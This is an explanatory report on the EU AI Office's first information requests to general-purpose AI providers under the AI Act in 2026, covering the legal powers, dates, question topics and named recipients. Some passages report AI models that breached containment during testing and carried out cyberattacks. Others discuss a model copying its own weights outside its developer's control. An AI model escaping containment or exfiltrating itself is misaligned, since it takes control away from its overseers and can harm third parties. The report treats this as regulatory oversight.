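# Which AI companies received the EU AI Office's first information requests under the AI Act

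## The rules for general-purpose AI models and the power to demand information

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not publish a list of the recipients.

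The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the trained networks on which companies build such products, like the language model that writes a chatbot's replies. The Act sets separate duties, investigative powers and fines for systems and models, which affects how binding the August letters were.

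### Who is a provider, and what a provider owes

Under Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person, company or public body that markets it under its own name or brand, whether it built the model itself or had someone else build it. The model can be paid or free. A company that pays a contractor to train a model and then sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, and so is a laboratory that offers its model as a free download. Under Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it makes no difference whether the provider is based in the EU or elsewhere.

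A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That is hard to measure, so in its 2025 guidelines for providers the Commission added an indicative threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, used in training. The threshold applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above it may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may exceptionally be general enough.

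Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first figure. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the lower figure. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text make 1.2 × 10^25, just over the higher one. Far fewer companies can afford a training run of that size than the smaller one, which is within the budget of fairly small companies.

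The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on grounds other than compute. In its guidance on AI agents, it mentions a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can be decisive.

Article 53 places four duties on providers of general-purpose models:

- They draw up technical documentation, which covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and keep it up to date for the AI Office and national authorities.
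- They give downstream firms, meaning companies that build products on the model, the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do.
- They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of text and data mining.
- They publish a training-content summary, on a Commission template, of the data they used to train the model.

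Some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt from the first two requirements. The summary is the only one of the four items that has to be public. Outsiders can check whether a company has published one, but the company can keep its technical documentation private until an authority uses its power to demand it.

Article 55 places four additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as incidents with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks,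 harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The code, a voluntary document from 2025, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and describes Meta as the most prominent non-signatory as of May 2026.

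Signing the Code has modest legal effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending law known as the AI Omnibus, states in its preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory can still be in breach. But the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. According to Christoph, the Commission has also promised in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, and has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail.

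### From duties without enforcement to formal powers

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for any model they placed on the market from that day on, but the Commission's power to enforce these rules began a year later, on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Omnibus delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these three dates.

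In August 2026, a provider could have had a new model subject to the full duties and an older one, still on sale, with another year to comply. If the AI Office had requested information about the older model, it would have had little compliance to assess beyond whether the model had reached the market early enough to qualify for the extra year.

In the year before it had formal powers, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with a provider about how it meets its duties. In a published answer about the August 2026 change, the European Commission called these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it expected to intensify them. It reserved the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Three weeks after the powers began, the AI Office had written formally to more than 30 companies. It seems unlikely that 30 dialogues had failed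 by then. The number is more consistent with one option Christoph raised in May, that the AI Office could send requests to all signatories of the Code as a routine baseline for supervision instead of waiting for a particular failure. Either approach is lawful, because Article 91 does not require a failed dialogue before a request.

### How a request works

Article 91 of the AI Act sets out the power to demand documents and information. The description below is based on the European Commission's *Article 91*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026.

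Before it sends anything, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. This step is optional.

The Commission can then ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to draw up, or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach, so receiving a request is not evidence that a company did anything wrong. For AI systems, the AI Office does need reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance before it opens a formal investigation. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, can also ask the Commission to send a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own tasks and that the request is proportionate.

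The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to weigh the interests of everyone concerned against the need to move the investigation along when it sets a time limit under the AI Act. These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They let a provider ask for an extension if it gives reasons and asks before the time runs out.

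The provider or its representative must answer a request for information. A company outside the EU will often answer through its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that it appoints to deal with the AI Office. Lawyers may reply for their clients, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Both violations fall under the same point of the article and carry the same maximum fine.

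### Whether a "simple request" binds

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. This term has a specific legal meaning in EU enforcement. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), the Commission can seek information by simple request or by formal decision. A company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, though it must not give a false reply. It must answer a request made by formal decision. If the term has the same meaning here, a recipient could ignore the August letter and risk a fine only if a formal decision followed.

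The AI Act does contain such an arrangement, but for AI systems rather than models. The AI Omnibus added Article 75a, which covers the AI Office's supervision of two kinds of AI systems: those whose maker (or another firm in the same group) also developed the underlying model, and those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can ask for information about these systems "by simple request or by decision". In a simple request, it must tell the company that it doesn't have to reply, but that any reply must be correct. In a decision, it must mention the right to go to the EU's Court of Justice, and it can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to answer. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported at the time that the distinction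 came out of negotiations among the member states.

No such distinction exists for models. The AI Omnibus amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, or between Article 99 and the Act's closing provisions, so Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 remain as first passed. The implementing regulation does not add the distinction either. It provides for a decision when the Commission seeks access to a model, but has only one category for information, "requests for documentation or other information".

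As the Act is worded, the first letter is already binding. Article 91 states that the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for a fine for non-compliance without requiring a reminder or a second letter. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also said before the powers began that requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026.

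Article 91 requires the Commission to warn recipients about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for failing to reply. This gap may explain the title, because a letter that follows the article exactly would closely resemble a simple request under competition law. Alternatively, the AI Office may have borrowed the title from Article 75a, since many model providers also run chatbots that fall under it. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and questions about a model provider's own duties on those subjects belong under Article 91.

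The Commission could still choose not to fine companies that don't reply. Article 101 permits fines but does not require them, so officials could treat a first letter as an invitation and save penalties for companies that ignore a follow-up. If the Commission stated this in its letters, a company that didn't reply would have a decent argument in court, because EU law protects people who rely on precise assurances from an authority. The Commission could, however, leave that assurance out of later letters. The assurance also would not protect a company that replied carelessly, since a false or misleading answer can draw a fine even where the company had no duty to reply.

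### What can follow a request

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers over models. Christoph describes these powers as escalating from document requests to evaluations to required measures, all backed by fines.

If the documents do not settle whether a provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (a software interface for sending it queries) or by other means, including its source code. Under the implementing regulation, this can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. Answering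 a questionnaire is less burdensome, so a provider has some reason to answer well enough to make an evaluation unnecessary.

Article 93 of the AI Act then lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter covers authorised representatives), mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only a request to mitigate a systemic risk requires a prior evaluation, so a missing copyright policy or training-content summary could lead straight from an information request to a demand for compliance. The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue before requesting measures, and if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

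The Commission can use any of these powers without first opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures by decision before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and find an infringement on first examination.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for access to the Commission's file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

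The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, so a start-up with sales of €10 million could in principle be fined more than its annual revenue.

Article 101 sets no lower cap on fines for smaller model providers. Under Article 99, which covers fines over AI systems, small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. The AI Omnibus extended that rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the smaller category, but only for fines under Article 99. If the rule applied to model providers, a qualifying company with a turnover of €200 million would risk at most €6 million. A small model provider has to rely on the Commission's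 general duty to set a proportionate fine, with regard to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and on the Court's power to reduce it.

Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for companies that ignore or obstruct a request, so a provider that refuses to answer questions about its copyright policy risks the same maximum as one that has no policy. Christoph gives a lower maximum for such companies, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures correspond to a provision of Article 99 on misleading answers to authorities.

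The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct in question, or after the conduct ends if it continues. Each request for information about that conduct restarts the five years, up to an outer limit of ten. For example, if a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission could fine it until October 2031. Another request about the matter in 2030 would extend that to some point in 2035.

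## What was sent in August 2026, when, and what it asked

Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and other Commission spokespeople have described the August letters only in outline. The only account from the recipients' side comes from Andreas Mätzler, whose firm, Prighter, acts as a representative for providers of general-purpose models. These accounts mostly agree on dates and subjects, but less so on how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

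### The dates

The exact date the letters were sent, Monday 24 August, comes from Mätzler, who wrote about them in December. Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv, published on Wednesday 26 August, supports this date. She said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the letters must have gone out between Monday and Wednesday.

- **24 August:** The AI Office sends the requests. The same day Virkkunen says publicly that the AI Act provides safeguards against hostile actors who want to exploit AI, according to Borak (2026), in *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*.
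- **26 August:** Euractiv publishes the interview in which Virkkunen discloses the requests. That afternoon Borak reports that a Commission spokesman has confirmed them and given the figure of more than 30 companies.
- **29–30 August:** Virkkunen writes about the requests on LinkedIn and says that the recipients are located across the world.
- **1 September:** The Commission confirms the requests to the wider press, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier describes their subjects.
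- **9 October:** Virkkunen describes the requests to the AI Act's scientific panel.
- **14 October:** She mentions them again in a speech in Dublin.

Many later reports give the wrong sending date. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September, and other reports give 29 August, the Saturday of the weekend when Virkkunen posted. Both dates are too late, because Euractiv reported the story on 26 August. The September date probably comes from an AFP story, carried by The Star, that opens with the EU saying on 1 September that it had begun to use its powers. A hurried reader could easily mistake the date of that statement for the date of the letters. The spokesman had already confirmed the requests to Borak six days before the statement.

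The correct date means the AI Office wrote to companies 22 days after its powers began, slightly sooner than the incorrect date implied. On 9 October Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. At least some companies had therefore replied within 46 days. This is only a rough guide to how long recipients had to answer, because some may have had a much shorter deadline and others may have obtained an extension.

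### Questions about security and safety

Virkkunen gave Euractiv the most detailed public description of the safety questions. She said the Commission wanted to make sure that the developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for the infrastructure their models run on. The main point, she said, was how they prevent humans or AI from stealing the model.

A thief would want the model's weights, the file of parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring, or train it further to stop it refusing harmful requests. The provider cannot recall a stolen copy. Virkkunen's mention of AI as a possible thief could cover an AI agent that breaks into a developer's network on someone's behalf, or a model that copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

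According to Euractiv, the Commission also wanted to know:

- how much access developers give to outside evaluators, meaning people who test a model but don't work for the company that made it;
- what developers do with safety recommendations that come from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

The level of access largely determines what an outside evaluator can find. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product will learn how the model behaves with its filters on. Finding out what the model could do for someone who got around those filters takes deeper access, such as access to a version without them. The question about recommendations complements the one about access, since a company could give evaluators generous access and then ignore what they report.

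Some of these questions follow the text of Article 55 more closely than others. The article's cybersecurity duty covers both a model with systemic risk and the model's physical infrastructure, almost exactly as Virkkunen described. The article also requires providers to evaluate their models, but not to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice goes further, so the AI Office can compare a signatory's answer with its commitments, while a company that hasn't signed has more room to argue that internal testing is enough. Monitoring after release is connected to the duty to track and report serious incidents, because a provider has to notice an incident before it can report it.

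In October Virkkunen put more emphasis on keeping models contained. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting, which the European Commission says it convened to discuss incidents of loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build more capable AI) and the monitorability of models (roughly, how well people can follow what a model is doing). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered three topics, one of which was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

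Protecting a model from theft and containing it are partly different jobs, and a company could do one well and the other badly. To prevent theft, a company encrypts the model's weights and limits which employees and machines can reach them. To contain a model, it limits what the model can reach while it works, such as the internet, other computers or stored passwords. Virkkunen may have been spelling out something already in the August letters, or she may have chosen the part most relevant to a meeting about loss of control, after a summer in which models under test had got into outside systems.

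Five days later Virkkunen spoke at the International AI Summit in Dublin, which Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions* describes as the official launch of European AI Innovation Month. In the passage Constantin quotes, she said the requests addressed "issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These are probably the three topics she had mentioned to the panel, and they closely match those in the August interview.

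It is unclear which letters Virkkunen meant in Dublin, but her broad list fits the letters of 24 August better than the AI Office's later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), based on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quotes her sentence in a report on requests to those two companies, but she named no company, as Constantin points out. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the loss-of-control requests as much more specific: the AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had changed as a result. The panel contributed questions to those requests after its meeting of 9 October, so those questions cannot have been in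 the August letters.

### Questions about copyright and transparency

Euractiv reported that the AI Office also asked companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules. Much of this concerns the training-content summary, which many developers had published only in cursory form or not at all. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

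The AI Office can see for itself whether a summary exists, so a formal letter is more useful for learning why one is missing, or for getting the details behind one that is too vague to help an author or publisher. A letter is also useful for checking whether the copyright policy works in practice, because outsiders can't easily tell, for instance, whether the software that collects training text from websites obeys the opt-outs it finds there.

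Reports often group copyright with "transparency", which has two meanings in the AI Act. For providers of models, it mainly means documentation and the training-content summary, while for AI systems it means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and labelling AI-generated content. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an early September account based on the Commission and the Italian news agency ANSA, lists documentation, copyrighted material and the labelling of generated content under transparency. Labelling was probably background and not part of the requests. Mätzler describes the recipients as providers of general-purpose models, and the spokesman told Borak that the requests concerned safety, security and how companies train their models.

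Mätzler's account suggests that the letters also covered more basic matters. He infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have used the year before enforcement to do the following:

- check whether their models meet the criteria for a general-purpose model and for systemic risk;
- draft the necessary documentation;
- appoint a representative;
- sign the Code of Practice, or comply with its three chapters in some other way.

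This list is what he thinks the AI Office expects, and the questions themselves may have had a different form. Still, it seems unlikely that he drew it from letters that dealt only with theft, evaluators and copyright. The list also fits Regnier's remark in The Star that the questionnaires concerned *mostly* safety and copyright.

The question of whether a model meets the criteria matters because providers have to work out for themselves whether their models pass the compute threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office often can't calculate this from public information, because many companies don't disclose a model's size or how much text it was trained on. If a company answers that its model falls below the threshold, it has made a formal statement, and the Commission can fine it if the statement is false.

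### What "more than 30" counts

The Commission's only figure is "more than 30", and news outlets disagree about what it counts. The number of companies that had to answer questions about safety depends on which interpretation is right.

Euractiv reports that the figure of more than 30 AI companies refers to those the Commission asked about copyright, and that the Commission separately asked leading developers about security and safety. Virkkunen did not say how many developers received the safety questions, only that they had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models and that not every provider had received a request.

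Borak, The Star and GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* attribute the safety questions to the requests as a whole. GRIP's article reports that the AI Office wrote to over 30 providers of general-purpose models. On this account, the office could have sent safety questions to anywhere from a handful of these companies to all of them.

According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security in late August and "subsequently" sought information on transparency and copyright.

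Mätzler gives no total, but he says that providers of general-purpose models received a request, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The safety questions Virkkunen described were presumably among these additional questions.

| Account | Companies with copyright questions | Companies with safety questions | All recipients |
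|---|---|---|---|
| Euractiv | More than 30 | Some leading developers | Not stated |
| Borak, The Star, GRIP | Not stated | Not stated | More than 30 |
| Dunya News | Not stated; asked later | More than 30 | Not stated |
| Mätzler | Probably all recipients | Providers of models with systemic risk | Not stated |

Suppose, for illustration, that the figure stands for 35 companies and that 10 received safety questions. If Mätzler is right about the structure, 35 companies received a letter and 10 of those letters were longer. Euractiv and Borak would then both be correct, because the 35 companies that received copyright questions would be all the companies that received any request. If the AI Office instead sent two separate sets of letters, between 35 and 45 companies could have received at least one, depending on how many received both. In the Reuters version, all 35 would have had to answer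 safety questions.

The Reuters version is the least likely of these. For it to be true, either more than 30 companies must have a model with systemic risk, or the AI Office must be asking companies about duties they do not have. Article 91 allows questions that help establish whether a duty applies, such as how much compute a company used, but it is harder to justify asking a company with a small model how it protects the weights from theft. The order of events is also doubtful, because Euractiv was already reporting the copyright requests on 26 August. If they came after the safety requests, the gap was at most two days, unless there was another round in September that no one else reported. The story also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, which is the limit for prohibited AI practices, while the limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

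Mätzler's description is probably closest to the truth, since it explains most of the other accounts and he deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers. But he knows his own clients' letters best, and these may not be typical. The clients he serves as authorised representative are likely to be foreign, because companies based in the EU do not need one. His firm is also paid to help companies with requests like these, which gives him some reason to present them as demanding.

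Virkkunen's remarks are also a little hard to reconcile with a common questionnaire. If the copyright questions went only to developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions, a leading developer with a good record on copyright might have received only safety questions. In that case the letters varied more than Mätzler suggests, and somewhat more companies received letters than received copyright questions. Both numbers could still be "more than 30", since that could mean 31 or 39.

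In either version, fewer companies than the headline figure had to answer the detailed safety questions. At most, these were all the providers with a systemic-risk model. There may have been fewer, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue. When she told the scientific panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, she was most likely describing this smaller group, whose answers concern the panel most.

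### What a request does and doesn't mean

The Star calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A request for information does not open an investigation or establish that a company has broken the law. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, Regnier similarly said in early September that there were only requests for information at this stage and that dialogue with the companies was continuing. Any formal proceedings and preliminary findings would come later.

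The Commission called the letters its first enforcement actions, which is fair because the AI Office was using an enforcement power for the first time. Some coverage has made them sound like more than information requests. The full headline of the early September account refers to the Commission's "first inspections", but nothing in the descriptions of the letters suggests that officials inspected anything. Euronews wrote in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, which is reasonable everyday English for officials asking pointed questions but does not mean that the Commission had opened formal proceedings. The AI Office briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions on 23 November, and the Commission's account of that meeting mentions requests for information but no proceedings against any company.

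Euractiv also reported that the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine. This is closer to competition law practice than to the wording of Articles 91 and 101, under which the first request is already binding. Euractiv did not attribute the description to Virkkunen or any other official, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission plans to treat companies that do not reply.

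## Which companies have been named, and on what evidence

The Commission named no recipients in August or September 2026, giving only their regions. The company names that circulated then came from journalists and commentators. Since October, Commission officials have named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, but have not made clear whether either received a letter on 24 August.

### How the first names entered circulation

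When Virkkunen disclosed the requests to Euractiv, she did not say which companies had received them, so Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them. None replied immediately.

Euractiv, not the Commission, chose the five companies. They are among the best-known developers of large models, four American and one French, so most reporters would have started with the same names. Euractiv also tagged the article with each company's name. A reader who looks up its coverage of Mistral will therefore find an article about the requests, although nothing in it shows that Mistral received one.

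The companies' silence is very weak evidence that they received requests. A company that has received a regulator's letter has good reason not to discuss it with a reporter the same afternoon, but many companies that haven't received one are also slow to answer such questions. Suppose, for illustration, that recipients fail to reply at once 95% of the time and other companies 80% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance that Mistral had received a letter at 50% should then raise it to about 54% on hearing nothing.

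Other reports mentioned companies because of hacking incidents involving their models. Borak noted that the requests came after incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The AFP report in The Star said that the Commission had not identified the recipients, then shortly afterwards described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Both reports were accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the requests had gone to the companies whose models were involved.

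By 3 September, Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, had stated as fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the recipients. It gives no source for the names. Zhang may have had one, but the names probably came from earlier coverage, since all three are on Euractiv's list of companies it had asked and Zhang cites Euractiv elsewhere in the piece. Google's name is less likely to have come from reports about the summer's incidents, because Borak's list of the companies involved included Meta and not Google.

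If so, the claim changed between 26 August, when Euractiv wrote that it had asked Google about a request and had not heard back, and 3 September, when Google was described as a recipient.

Zhang's article and Huxiu's short description of it differ on other details. Zhang writes that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, while the description gives that as the day the Commission sent them. Zhang counts the leading laboratories in addition to more than 30 other companies, while the description counts them among the 30. Zhang also writes that the Commission has not published the complete list, which could lead readers to think it had published part of one.

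### What the Commission has confirmed about OpenAI and Anthropic

Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that officials spoke to reporters on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to send formal requests. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. The officials expected more information from both companies and had not yet decided whether to follow up.

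In early September, after announcing the requests, the Commission confirmed that it had recently been in touch with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, but it did not say whether they were among the recipients. Commission spokesman Regnier told reporters that the Commission was in close contact with the companies but gave no details of the discussions.

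The Commission first officially named companies on 9 October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency dispatch, reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes this to an interview Virkkunen gave to the news agency dpa, and notes that the Commission had previously named no companies.

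Many English-language readers learned the names five days later from Euronews. On 17 October, Constantin attributed the two names to Euronews and said her outlet had not verified them. This made the names look less certain than they were, since Virkkunen had already given them to dpa.

Two later statements by Commission spokespeople leave no real doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. In November a spokesperson described the questions the Commission had put to both companies about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. The December statement is the strongest evidence about any recipient, because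 it is a direct quotation from the Commission and covers the replies as well as the requests. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

### Whether the two companies also received August letters

The Commission's statements show that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, but not that either received one of the letters of 24 August. Stanciuc, following Bloomberg, dates the requests about the summer's incidents to October. A company could have received an October request without being among the more than 30 that received letters in August.

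There is some reason to think that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Virkkunen has described at least some of the recipients as providers of the most advanced models. Few companies fit that description, and these two clearly do.

By 9 October dpa-AFX was reporting that the Commission had already demanded information from the two companies. The scientific panel contributed its questions only after its meeting that day, so Virkkunen must have been describing a request that the AI Office sent without the panel's questions. That request could have been the August letter, in which case she was naming two of the original recipients. Inside IT's article leans towards this reading, since it contrasts her remarks with the Commission's earlier refusal to name any of the 30.

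But the AI Office could also have sent both companies a separate request in the first days of October and asked the panel's questions in a later round. Uuk's newsletter gives this some support. It cites a report by Maximilian Henning, who broke the August story for Euractiv, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for *additional* information. "Additional" could mean a second formal round, but it could also mean a first formal request to companies that had already supplied information informally.

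The main reason for doubt is Virkkunen's remark that the August requests left out some providers already in very close dialogue with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic had been briefing the Commission since July. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. If that voluntary exchange lasted into September, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies most likely to have been left out of the August requests, even though commentators were quickest to name them as recipients.

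How far this counts against an August letter depends on what the dialogue covered. The AI Office would not necessarily have got answers to its August questions about theft, outside evaluators and copyright from talks about a model that broke out of a test. It could have been in weekly contact with OpenAI about the incident and still have had reason to send the general questionnaire. It therefore seems somewhat more likely than not that both companies received August letters. But Euractiv's account is also consistent with the opposite, and a plain answer from the Commission or either company would outweigh this reasoning.

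### The Chinese recipients

Until October, the only public evidence that Chinese companies had received requests was that the Commission's spokesman had mentioned Asia, which could have meant companies in Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

The claim that some recipients were Chinese comes from a dpa interview with Virkkunen, a senior Commission official. According to Inside IT, she said that the Commission had also formally required several Chinese firms to share further information. She did not name them, and Inside IT cites no Chinese company confirming that it had received a request. English-language coverage does not appear to name the firms either.

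The Chinese firms Virkkunen mentioned probably received their requests in August, when letters went to a much larger group than in October, including companies in Asia. Other reports say the October requests concerned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the AI Office would have had no obvious reason to include Chinese developers. Virkkunen could also have meant a later request that nobody has reported separately.

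All of this rests on one sentence, a paraphrase of Virkkunen that Inside IT got from two news agencies. The sentence describes the request as *verbindlich*, German for "binding". If Virkkunen used that word or an English equivalent, she was treating the letters as compulsory despite the title "Simple request for information". But an agency journalist may equally have chosen the word, so it only slightly strengthens the argument, based on the wording of Article 91, that recipients have to reply.

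DeepSeek is the Chinese company readers are most likely to have seen mentioned alongside the AI Office. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and gave OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of the American and Chinese companies it would watch. The office sent its letters more than three weeks later, so the article cannot be evidence of who received them. DeepSeek is a reasonable guess because its models are well known, but China has enough other large developers, such as Alibaba, that "several Chinese firms" might not include it.

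### The names compared

The table grades the evidence separately for the August letters and the October requests. "Inferred" means that other facts point to a company, but nobody has confirmed it. "No evidence" means that none of the accounts described here shows that the company received a request, though it may have received one.

| Company | Who mentioned it, and when | Basis | August letters | October requests |
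|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Huxiu, 3 September; dpa-AFX, 9 October; Stanciuc, 6 December | No source given; Virkkunen interview; Commission spokesperson | Inferred | Confirmed by the Commission |
| Anthropic | Huxiu, 3 September; dpa-AFX, 9 October; Stanciuc, 6 December | No source given; Virkkunen interview; Commission spokesperson | Inferred | Confirmed by the Commission |
| Google | Euractiv, 26 August; Huxiu, 3 September | Asked for comment; no source given | No evidence | No evidence |
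| Meta | Euractiv, 26 August | Asked for comment | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mistral | Euractiv, 26 August | Asked for comment | No evidence | No evidence |
| DeepSeek | Fortune, 31 July | Example of a company the AI Office would monitor | No evidence | No evidence |
| Several unnamed Chinese firms | Inside IT, 12 October | Virkkunen interview | Inferred | No evidence of a separate request |

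Google, Meta and Mistral have the same grade but are not equally likely to have received a letter. Each company's likelihood depends on how the AI Office chose recipients and whether the company had failed to publish required documents.

At least 23 of the more than 30 August recipients are not named in the table, even if every named company received a letter and "several" Chinese firms means only two beyond DeepSeek. The most famous developers are therefore a small part of the group, and a list based on press reports would omit most of the recipients.

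### What the Commission is free to disclose

Article 91 has no rule on publishing the names of recipients. Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule, requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets and other confidential business information in particular, as well as the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits.

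This rule clearly covers much of what companies wrote in their answers. For example, a description of how a developer guards its servers would be useful to a thief. It is less obvious that the rule covers the list of recipients, because the Commission drew up that list itself rather than obtaining it from the companies.

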